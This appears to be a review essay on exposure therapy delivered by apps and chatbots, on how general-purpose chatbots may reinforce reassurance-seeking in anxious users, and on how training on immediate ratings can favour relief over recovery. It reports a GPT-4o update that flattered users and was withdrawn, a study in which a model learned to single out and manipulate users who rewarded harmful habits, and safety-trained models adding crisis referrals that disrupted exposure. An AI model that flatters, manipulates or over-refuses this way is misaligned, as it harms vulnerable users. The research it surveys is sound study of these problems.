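Virtual reality lets users face a height or a flight without leaving home, but they still have to put on the headset. *Analysis of Usage Data from a Self-Guided App-Based Virtual Reality Cognitive Behavior* covers 96 people with a fear of heights who received an app called ZeroPhobia and a cardboard viewer. Sixty-six (69%) played at least one level, and most of those finished every level. The other 30 may have been too frightened to begin, lost interest or had trouble with the equipment.

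Those who played spent 24 minutes in virtual reality on average, and their fear fell between the start and end of each level. More practice was associated with greater improvement, but only up to a point. This doesn't show how much practice would be best, because people chose when to stop.

Repeated use of an exposure app can change what people do in the real world. In *Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app to reduce fear*, 70 people with a fear of heights took a test on a lookout tower. One hour with the app made no significant difference, but after six more half-hour sessions at home, its users did much better than the control group.

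Gains can also last. In *Automated mobile virtual reality cognitive behavior therapy for aviophobia*, 153 people with a fear of flying were randomly assigned to an automated app or a waiting list. The dropout rate was 21%, and app users were still less afraid a year later than before treatment. These results concern specific fears, whose triggers a short simulation can reproduce fairly well. Social anxiety may be harder to treat this way, and Li (2025) notes in *Effectiveness of self-guided virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder* that systematic reviews of self-guided virtual reality for this disorder are still lacking.

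### Chatbots built for exposure

A language model can play the other person in a feared conversation. Zhang, Tsang and Peng (2024), in *VChatter*, first surveyed 36 people with social anxiety through a university forum. On a seven-point scale, those with milder anxiety rated the likely usefulness of a virtual conversation partner at 6.3 on average, compared with 4.7 among those with more severe anxiety. Six people, all with severe anxiety, had little interest in using one and refused any form of social interaction. Some of the people who most avoid social interaction may therefore be the least interested in a chatbot.

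In VChatter, one agent plays a therapist who asks about the user's fears and plans the exposures. Other agents then play people in conversations of low, medium and high difficulty, with spoken replies. Ten people used the system for six days, and Zhang and colleagues report reductions in social anxiety, loneliness and avoidance. A study this small and short can show that the system is usable and reveal problems with its design, but it can't show that the system caused the improvement or that users became more willing to talk to real people.

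Zhang and colleagues made the agents friendly and outgoing because users wanted this. Their friendliness may help people start, but someone who expects rejection learns little from a partner designed to be kind. In Craske's terms, the conversation might hardly violate their expectations.

*Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ImaginalExpoBot, a chatbot the researchers designed with five therapists. Users choose one of eight situations to imagine, such as a party or a job interview, and answer questions about what they would see, hear, think and feel. The chatbot turns the answers into a script and an audio recording, which users can play repeatedly.

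Nineteen people used it for two weeks and completed 88 exercises, an average of between four and five each. That is encouraging, but each participant received a $40 gift card, and the researchers had excluded anyone with severe symptoms. The count also doesn't show how often people replayed their recordings, the part that most resembles ordinary exposure homework.

One therapist thought the recordings would cause "a small spike" in anxiety that stayed within a helpful range. This was an impression rather than a measurement of users' distress, and the five therapists who evaluated the chatbot had also helped to design it. They had advised focusing on everyday details rather than catastrophes, which may make the exercise easier to tolerate but could also leave out the outcome a person fears most. Some participants said the scripts had helped them prepare for an interview or for meeting a roommate,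 while another felt the chatbot had merely repeated their own words.

### Trials of general therapy chatbots

The larger trials mostly measured symptoms and time spent talking to the chatbot. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They compared four weeks of use with a waiting list and assessed participants again at eight weeks. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* as the first randomised trial of a chatbot trained on clinically relevant data. The trial's main outcomes were changes in symptoms, which can't show whether anyone faced a feared situation.

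A larger trial in *JAMA Network Open* randomly assigned 995 university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), anxiety scores in the chatbot group were about 2.2 points lower than in either of the other groups, on a 0-to-21 scale. Three months after treatment, the advantage was 1.7 points over group therapy and 2.1 over the waiting list. Group therapy was a weak comparison because it had reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list had.

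ReachMD reports that chatbot users were active on three days a week and spent 83 minutes a week in conversation, and that 61% were still active in week 12. It does not report how many exposures they did. More engaged students improved more, but discussing a party is a very different exercise from going to one. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, which appears to analyse the same trial, reports that neither treatment significantly affected PTSD symptoms.

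Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ChatMind, an app that used a different approach, solution-focused therapy, in which the user identifies a problem and looks for a small step towards solving it. Among 147 adults, neither ChatMind nor ordinary ChatGPT reduced anxiety significantly more than no treatment over three weeks, though both reduced depression on one of two scales. Only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions. The study had no later follow-up.

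Hull and colleagues followed 305 users of a chatbot called Ash for ten weeks. Anxiety and depression fell, but the study had no control group, and two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes Ash. The researchers did not analyse what users discussed. These studies suggest that talking to a chatbot can reduce symptoms for weeks or months, but they provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots can get people to do exposure.

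### Design choices that might reduce avoidance

Several programmes include features meant to get people to start and finish exercises. *Development of 'learn to dare!'* (Simon, de Hullu and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned online treatment for anxious children that combines many of them. Children state what they expect to happen before varied exposures, receive automatic reminders and have a personal trainer. The researchers planned a trial with 240 children, but a good result would not show which feature had helped.

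The public-speaking trial described earlier gives some support for written predictions, because people improved more if they worked on their predictions. However, it measured how well exposure worked, not whether people were more likely to do it. Graded steps seem a sensible way to make starting easier, and most ZeroPhobia users who tried one level finished them all. We can't tell how much the gradual approach contributed, because there was no comparison group that started at the hardest level.

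Reminders alone may not be enough. The student programme sent inactive users up to three emails a week, but 27% completed no sessions. Payment might help, though the evidence is indirect. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, 38% of socially anxious students completed at least five modules of a programme. In an earlier trial that paid participants about $32 for completing assessments, 65% finished the same programme. The trials also differed in other ways, and payment could encourage people to click through modules without practising.

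The most direct evidence is for scheduled calls, because the BT Steps trial randomly assigned people to receive them and measured exposure homework. The trial had only 22 patients in each group, so it needs repeating in newer programmes, including chatbots that could ask on a set day whether the user had done the planned exercise.

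## How general-purpose chatbots respond to anxious users

Chatbots built for exposure offer exercises, but many anxious people turn instead to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no treatment plan and respond to whatever the user brings up. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which almost half of 499 American adults who said they had a mental health condition had used a chatbot for psychological support within the past year. Anxious users often want to feel better right away, and a comforting reply can help, but clinicians worry that this relief keeps the anxiety going. The evidence so far comes from users' accounts, clinical observation and simulated conversations.

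### The reassurance cycle

Suppose Ruth notices her heart pounding the evening before a trip to the supermarket and wonders whether this time she really will faint. She asks a chatbot, and it replies that a pounding heart is common in anxiety and doesn't mean she is about to collapse. Her fear drops within seconds. But because asking brought relief, she is more likely to ask again when the next doubt appears, and an hour later she asks whether skipping dinner makes fainting more likely. She has also missed a chance to find out whether the first doubt would have faded without an answer.

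*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) describes research on health anxiety in which reassurance briefly reduces fear but strengthens the belief that the threat needed checking. Repeated checking also weakens people's confidence that the danger has passed. Pan and colleagues think the same happens in panic, where reassurance can act as a safety behaviour. If Ruth gets through the queue after reading five comforting replies, she can credit the replies, as she could the tranquilliser in her pocket.

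Family and friends often provide the reassurance. This is a form of accommodation, which is help that spares an anxious person distress and so supports avoidance or compulsions. Ruth's husband accommodated her fear by going shopping with her. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) describes how people with OCD ask others for reassurance that an obsession is untrue, confess things to hear that they did nothing wrong, and ask for help with decisions. Accommodation tends to make OCD worse.

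A chatbot can keep answering an anxious user's questions all night, while other people eventually get tired of answering. In an interview by Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude gives the example of someone who keeps asking their partner whether the stove is off. After three or four times, the partner stops answering, and the exchange becomes awkward for both of them.

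A single answer does not necessarily do harm. In the public-speaking trial described earlier, people who questioned their anxious predictions before giving speeches did about as well as those who questioned them afterwards. The first reply may also teach Ruth something about panic, but by the tenth she is probably asking only for relief.

### What users report

Barkhuff analysed 100 posts about AI, most of them from 2025, on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it would destroy the world, and 31 described using AI to carry out compulsions. These users sought reassurance from AI, confessed to it or asked it to make decisions, as people with OCD also do with other people.

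Some posters used a chatbot to avoid bothering family or friends. One thought their friends believed they were better, when they had only started sending their obsessive thoughts to ChatGPT. Another found its reassurance more specific than anything from a web search and compared the habit to an addiction.

One poster wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of an OCD spiral, while another had felt more anxious since they started using it. Chatbots behaved inconsistently. ChatGPT had stopped answering one person's reassurance questions, but another person reported that a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions.

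Barkhuff concludes from 31 forum posts that current chatbots harm people with OCD, but the posts can't establish this. They came from a keyword search of one forum, where people with a problem are more likely to post, and Barkhuff coded them alone. They therefore can't show how common it is to seek reassurance from chatbots. Reports of quick relief also aren't evidence for or against the reassurance cycle, in which relief comes first and trouble later.

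#### Three years of panic and ChatGPT

Pan and colleagues followed one person, the first author, for much longer. He has panic disorder and studied his own ChatGPT conversations alongside diaries, clinical records and interviews with people who knew him. Between July 2023 and June 2026 he had 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms and used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

He sorted 792 of ChatGPT's replies by their main purpose, and 636 had a clear one.

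| Main purpose of the reply | Replies |
|---|---|
| Explaining a symptom | 207 |
| Checking whether he needed medical help | 155 |
| Reassuring him | 114 |
| Interrupting repeated checking | 97 |
| Suggesting something to do | 63 |

ChatGPT thus tried to interrupt his checking almost as often as it responded mainly with reassurance. In one episode, he reported a blood pressure of 150/90, and ChatGPT replied that this number alone was not an emergency. He measured again and got nearly 160. When he wrote that the reading was "finally" 125/79, ChatGPT pointed out that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe, and asked him to stop. He then said he had taken more than 30 measurements in half an hour. Whether he stopped after that is unknown.

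A rule for when to stop monitoring did not always satisfy him. In January 2026, ChatGPT gave him criteria for when he could stop monitoring his blood pressure after two or three days. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and offered another set of criteria.

Other replies seem to have taught him something lasting rather than just brought brief relief. During one attack, his hands and feet went numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body, and he later found the same sensation much less frightening. But breathing into a paper bag also came up in the same conversation, and this is unsafe according to current guidance. In another episode, ChatGPT listed serious reactions to a tranquilliser he had just taken, which gave him new symptoms to look for as his panic was starting to ease.

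Over the three years, his full panic attacks became much less frequent, and he called friends and family less often during attacks. He felt better able to cope, though he may have been asking ChatGPT for some of the reassurance he used to seek from people. He also took medication for much of this time and saw a counsellor every month, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT helped him or slowed his progress.

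#### A case of growing self-doubt

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes Hailey (a pseudonym), a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Within two years she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails, often going through several drafts and asking whether each one sounded aggressive. She also asked it what a romantic partner's messages meant and whether graduate schools would accept her.

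ChatGPT made Hailey more confident in the short term but less confident in her own judgement later. Asking it about her applications increased her distress, yet she found it hard to stop. She knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, but then she sought reassurance about those answers too by asking whether it was "just saying that".

Armstrong used no standard measures and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Hailey had sought reassurance from other people long before she used AI. She used ChatGPT most during uncertain times, such as a breakup, which could have lowered her confidence anyway.

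In Frank's interviews, 24 adults with self-reported OCD talked mainly about AI in health care and less about reassurance. Many accepted AI as an addition to human care but worried about errors and privacy, and they did not think it could replace a clinician's judgement or empathy. One participant thought that treating OCD as just anxiety makes it a lot worse. The interviews took place between May and December 2024, so they may not reflect how people with OCD use chatbots now.

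### A model based on clinical observation

In 2026, Aboujaoude and his colleague Ashley Golden proposed a model, based on their work with patients, of how general-purpose chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. Aboujaoude told Hepburn that he had noticed over the previous six to ten months that chatbots seemed to reinforce reassurance seeking and perfectionism in particular.

One of his patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he had to find the best route, times and price. With a chatbot, he spent 10 or 12 hours. A travel agent would have lost patience, and a therapist would have challenged the perfectionism, but the chatbot kept helping him look for something better.

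Aboujaoude argues that several features of chatbots strengthen the habit of seeking reassurance. They are always available, tend to agree with the user, sound confident and create none of the awkwardness that would end a repetitive conversation between people. They also bring immediate relief, and he argues that when the doubt returns, only the same immediate reassurance calms the person. He believes that chatbots may even cause anxiety in people who never had it.

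In a discussion reported by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA), other clinicians warned that chatbot reassurance can ease obsessions in the moment but often strengthens the cycle over time. The psychiatric hospital Sheppard Pratt warns that chatbots default to reassurance, particularly on taboo subjects, and can't detect when someone is using exposure itself as a compulsion, for example by doing very intense exercises only to make the discomfort go away.

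The model is a plausible hypothesis that fits what therapists know about reassurance from people. But clinics mostly see people who are struggling. Someone who asked a chatbot one question, felt better and went out has no reason to tell a psychiatrist. The patient with the travel plans might have spent longer on them anyway if his OCD was getting worse. The idea that chatbots cause new anxiety disorders has even less support, because showing this would require knowing how the people who developed them would have fared without a chatbot.

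### Simulated exposure sessions

Researchers can use invented patients to test chatbots' replies without putting real patients at risk. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four language models 250 moments from synthetic prolonged exposure sessions for PTSD and had them reply as the therapist. Three other models judged each reply on criteria that included whether it acknowledged the patient's distress and whether it was therapeutically appropriate, meaning consistent with what a therapist following the protocol would say.

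Another model had sorted the scenarios into four levels of severity. In the table, scores run from 0 to 1, and the number of scenarios is in brackets.

| Model | Acknowledgment, highest severity (6) | Appropriateness, routine (12) | Appropriateness, second-highest severity (175) | Appropriateness, highest severity (6) | Replies with "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 34.4% |
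| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.6% |

Across all scenarios, three of the models scored close to 1 for acknowledgment. A user would probably have found their replies warm and caring, even when the judges thought the replies disrupted the treatment.

The most common problem was premature grounding, which means directing someone's attention too early to their present surroundings, such as the room or the feeling of their feet on the floor. In one scenario, a patient recounting a car crash rates their distress at 8. In the memory, the car has stopped spinning and is facing oncoming traffic, and the patient can't move. The reference reply, from a model trained on the protocol, is only a request for a distress rating, so the patient stays with the memory.

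Qwen's reply reminded the patient that they were "currently safe in this room" and suggested a slow breath. Gemini's reply told the patient to notice their feet on the floor and to contact a crisis line if they felt unable to cope. Both replies turned attention away from the memory the exercise was meant to address.

Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. When a patient recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens, its reply included advice to follow instructions from the authorities at the scene. The judges also flagged 274 replies that mentioned crisis services during exercises that did not call for them. Only two of these came from Sonnet.

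#### What the scores can and cannot establish

The scores at the highest severity are very imprecise because six scenarios and three judges give only 18 verdicts per model. A score of 0.33 means that six of those verdicts were favourable. Suhas BN and colleagues also report Sonnet's score at this level as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another. The 175 scenarios at the next level down are better evidence, and the decline there was milder.

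No human clinician scored the replies, and the judges often disagreed about which were appropriate. One approved 90% of replies on average and another only 52%, apparently because the stricter judge recognised the exercise as exposure therapy while the other treated it as an ordinary supportive conversation. They agreed about false reassurance no more often than expected by chance, so the study can't show how often it occurred.

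Counting the phrase "you are safe" does not solve this problem. Sonnet used it in about a third of its replies and got the best scores, while GPT-OSS-20B hardly ever used it and got the worst. In the car-crash scenario, Sonnet received full marks for a reply that included "I'm right here with you". Craske might object to that too, because a therapist's presence can act as a safety signal.

Grounding can also be appropriate. Therapists reduce the intensity of exposure when a trauma memory overwhelms a patient, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's handouts. Suhas BN and colleagues measured how closely replies followed a protocol but didn't measure recovery, so their results don't show that a calming sentence makes prolonged exposure less effective, or that patients would do better if a chatbot kept them at a distress rating of 8.

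#### Whether safety training is the cause

Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers use human feedback to make models helpful and cautious. A model that has learned to soothe people and refer them to crisis services may do the same during exposure. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not compare the same model with and without safety training. A model could also make these mistakes because it didn't recognise the exercise. The model that sorted the scenarios also seems not to have recognised it, since it put the hostage memory in the highest category, which was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

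A second test gives the explanation mixed support. The same four models did 146 exercises in questioning unhelpful thoughts, plus 29 versions with added signs of distress, such as a statement about self-harm. Qwen and Gemini, which had done badly in the exposure scenarios, were almost unaffected by the added distress. Sonnet, which had done best, added safety messages in 31% of those exercises. Suhas BN and colleagues count these messages as interference, but many therapists would want to ask about safety when a client mentions self-harm.

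The four models are also no longer the newest, and the differences between them suggest that a finding about one may not apply to its successor.

### Simulated users who seek reassurance

Most anxious people who use a chatbot are not undergoing prolonged exposure. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to test more ordinary conversations. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

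A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance, becoming dependent on the chatbot or getting help with a risky action. The 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The model playing the user had instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out unsafe replies. A separate model then rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

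Chatbots' concerning behaviour was rated lowest with OCD and highest with psychosis and mania. Among the six user aims, ratings were lowest when users sought reassurance or quick relief. With OCD, ratings were higher when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky action. Ratings usually rose during a conversation, but more gradually with OCD than with psychosis or mania.

These results don't fit easily with the fear that chatbots are especially bad for people with OCD. The chatbots may have handled reassurance seeking fairly well, as ChatGPT sometimes did for Pan and for one of the Reddit posters. Alternatively, SIM-VAIL may be better at detecting plainly dangerous replies, such as those encouraging a manic user's reckless plan, than replies that look harmless, such as telling someone they probably locked the door.

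The rating instructions covered this kind of harm by counting reassurance as concerning if it fuelled a cycle of repeated requests. But ten exchanges may be too few for a cycle to develop. If someone asked one question every night for three months, their chats would look like a series of short, harmless conversations. The scores for individual exchanges also excluded earlier exchanges, so they could not reflect that a user was asking the same thing for the eighth time.

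Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of the exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the model's at .49, slightly higher than the correlation between two doctors (.41). The model was about as reliable as a doctor, but the doctors did not agree closely with each other. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Like the model, the doctors saw only one exchange at a time.

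The chatbots differed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of about 1, followed by GPT-5 with about 3. Grok 4 did worst, with the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. The researchers used the developers' programming interfaces, so the chatbots lacked features of the consumer products, such as memory of earlier conversations. Memory could matter a good deal for reassurance seeking, because it might help a chatbot notice that a user keeps asking the same question, or make its comfort more personal and harder to give up.

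In another experiment, the researchers took conversations that had become concerning and replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's behaviour was less concerning by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Changing one reply can therefore affect the chatbot's later behaviour, at least with simulated users, but the effect was small.

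### What happens to anxious users over time

The reassurance cycle is said to develop over weeks and months, but very little evidence covers that timescale. None of the studies described here followed anxious people, recorded how often they asked a chatbot for reassurance, and measured whether their symptoms, avoidance or compulsions got worse.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that anxious people may turn to chatbots without becoming more anxious as a result. However, general dependence is not the same as reassurance seeking, and an average across all adolescents could hide harm to a few with OCD.

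The ChatGPT group in Kuta's trial showed no sign of rapid harm, but three weeks is a short time for a habit to form.

There is equally little evidence that a chatbot would help by refusing to reassure people. Ruth might learn to let a doubt pass, or she might lie awake frightened and cancel the trip to the supermarket. Refusal could also be dangerous if her symptoms had a medical cause. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning anxious people to an ordinary chatbot or to one that answers a worry once and then encourages them to carry on without another answer. They would need to measure how users feel after each reply, as well as what they avoid, how often they ask and how severe their symptoms are several months later.

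## What follows for assistants rewarded for immediate relief

A chatbot's training partly determines whether it answers Ruth's tenth question about fainting or encourages her to let the doubt pass. Developers often train chatbots using ratings that people give right after reading a reply. Like the distress ratings that therapists collect at the end of an exercise, these reflect how someone feels at that moment, which may be a poor guide to how they will be doing a month later.

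### How assistants learn from ratings

An assistant starts as a language model trained to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company then trains the model on examples of ideal replies, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes those with high reward scores more likely. The scores reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

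Some scores come from a preference model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies people will choose. A common version uses this formula:

**Chance that people prefer reply A to reply B** = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 69 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the preference model learns to score A about 0.8 higher. Developers can also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products.

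This kind of rating can't reflect anything that happens after the user gives it. If Ruth reads a comforting reply on Friday night, presses thumbs-up and cancels her supermarket trip on Saturday, the training data will contain only the thumbs-up. Even if she could change her rating, she might not, because she may be grateful for a reason to stay at home.

OpenAI had trouble with such ratings in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Some expert testers had felt that the model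 behaved slightly oddly, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. But it had evidence that users liked the model and still had to withdraw it within days.

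### The argument from relief to avoidance

For anxious users, the concern goes beyond flattery:

1. People's ratings partly reflect how a reply makes them feel at the time.
2. Anxious people can get relief by avoiding what they fear, or from reassurance that serves the same purpose.
3. Avoidance helps to keep anxiety going.
4. Training a model to earn high ratings may therefore favour replies that keep anxiety going.

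#### Ratings and feelings

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people's immediate reactions to a chatbot can differ from its longer-term effects. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warmer versions improved mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the colder ones. People also found them more engaging, though this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health.

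A developer who relied on the early ratings would have chosen a warmer model for a benefit that didn't last. But the warmth did no detectable harm to emotional health, and the participants came from the general public, not anxiety clinics.

Studies of sycophancy give the argument weaker support. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies in three collections of human preferences. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in one collection favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

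Reassurance also differs from sycophancy. If Ruth fears that she is about to faint and a chatbot tells her that she almost certainly isn't, it is correctly disagreeing with her. A test for false agreement would pass that reply no matter how many times she asked, though it might flag a reply that agreed the supermarket was too dangerous to visit.

Some people approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. These users often showed signs of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. The share stayed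 above average when users had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. People who gradually avoid more and more situations may also not notice the harm.

#### Relief and avoidance

The evidence that avoidance and reassurance bring relief comes mainly from therapy, with some from forum posts about chatbots by people with OCD. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbots because talking to one carries no risk of rejection, and would then get less practice with people. The prediction is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it on socially anxious users.

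The claim that avoidance maintains anxiety is also an inference from therapy research. Exposure therapy works on average, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it, just as a painkiller's success doesn't prove that headaches come from a lack of painkillers. The alprazolam experiment, in which an easier first flight led to a harder second one, is a closer parallel, but the relief came from a drug. In the 1986 agoraphobia experiment, patients who left a situation while frightened and later went back did as well as those who stayed, so brief relief may do little harm if the person returns. A reply could help Ruth if it calms her enough to enter the shop, but probably won't if it makes staying at home easier.

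#### From ratings to trained behaviour

The conclusion about training is the least certain part of the argument. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits while treating other users appropriately. But the researchers designed these users to reward the behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users do.

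Sharma and colleagues found less cause for alarm when they tested a preference model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to undermine the user's independence as replies taken at random. High ratings for conversations that undermine independence do not automatically lead to training that favors them, especially when developers combine the ratings with other signals.

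None of these researchers trained a model on anxious people's ratings and then measured what those people avoided.

### A worked example

Suppose 300 people with Ruth's problem each plan two supermarket trips a week for four weeks. A developer randomly assigns 100 of them to each of three assistants. When someone mentions a worry about fainting, one assistant reassures them, one supports the plan, and one replies harshly. A separate group of raters compares the replies in pairs. Of these raters, 69% prefer the reassuring reply to the one that supports the plan, and 80% prefer the one that supports the plan to the harsh one. All the numbers are invented.

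| Usual reply | Preference score | Average trips missed, out of 8 | Score minus 0.3 per missed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures her as often as she asks and says that ordering online is fine | 0.8 | 5 | −0.7 |
| Answers once, asks what she expects to happen and supports her plan to go | 0.0 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Refuses any comfort and tells her to go at the busiest time | −1.4 | 6 | −3.2 |

Training on the preference score alone would favour the reassuring reply, whose users miss five trips out of eight. If the developer subtracts 0.3 for each missed trip, the supportive reply scores slightly higher. With a penalty of 0.2, the reassuring reply would still score higher, at −0.2 compared with −0.4. The two replies tie at a penalty of 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27. Someone must therefore decide how much immediate satisfaction a missed trip is worth, as well as measure avoidance.

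The harsh reply has both the lowest rating and the most missed trips, so a developer can't treat users' discomfort as evidence that a reply is good for them. Real users might behave differently from these invented ones. If reassurance gave most of them the confidence to go, the reassuring assistant could have both the highest rating and the fewest missed trips.

### Objections

Most people who ask a chatbot about a worry are not in treatment and don't need to be, which is a good reason not to withhold reassurance from everyone. If 50 of every 1,000 people who ask about a racing heart are caught in a reassurance cycle, refusing to answer could help at most those 50 and would deny useful information to the other 950. Ratings would still be a problem, because the average would mostly reflect the 950 and could hide a bad effect of reassurance on the 50.

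Comfort is often the right response. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis doesn't need a behavioural experiment. Sharma and colleagues note that immediate safety should come before independence when a user is in crisis. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising models for users' well-being, warns that training can teach models to confuse empathy with endorsement. An assistant can tell Ruth that her fear sounds awful without agreeing that she should cancel.

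Exposure without supervision can also do harm. Therapists choose situations safe enough to face, whereas a chatbot may know only what the user has typed. A woman who is afraid to go home may have a violent partner, and chest pain that feels like panic may be a heart attack. Many people have completed self-guided exposure programmes, but researchers often screened participants first. An assistant should therefore be much slower to propose an exposure than to support one the user has planned with a professional.

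An assistant should not conclude from a few messages that someone has panic disorder. But it doesn't need a diagnosis to avoid recommending that Ruth cancel, or to notice that she has asked the same question eight times. It can point out the repetition and ask whether another answer would help.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. Patients agree to exposure after a therapist explains it and can refuse any exercise, but a chatbot user who asks whether a symptom is dangerous has not agreed to have comfort withheld. An assistant that secretly withheld it for the user's own good would replace the user's judgement with its developer's, even if the therapy research were much stronger than it is. This is a reason to ask users while they are calm how they want the assistant to respond when they are distressed, and then to follow their answer.

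Finally, distress would be no better a training target than relief. Richter and colleagues found no benefit from deliberately raising patients' fear, and a model trained to make anxious people uncomfortable could easily drive them away. The problems with immediate ratings are a reason to measure what people can do later, whether or not a reply felt pleasant.

### Possible remedies

#### Measuring what happens later

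The most direct remedy is to collect the missing information. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people twice rated 71 conversations, most of them about homework, with an average of about two days between ratings. Their trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. This was the only significant change among five measures (*p* = .045), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing all five.

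The method would also have trouble detecting avoidance, because deciding not to fly usually leaves no record, such as a booking email. A system for anxious users would have to ask them what they had meant to do.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether a model can learn from later outcomes without waiting for them. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. An AI model, rather than people, gave the ratings during training. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

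| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

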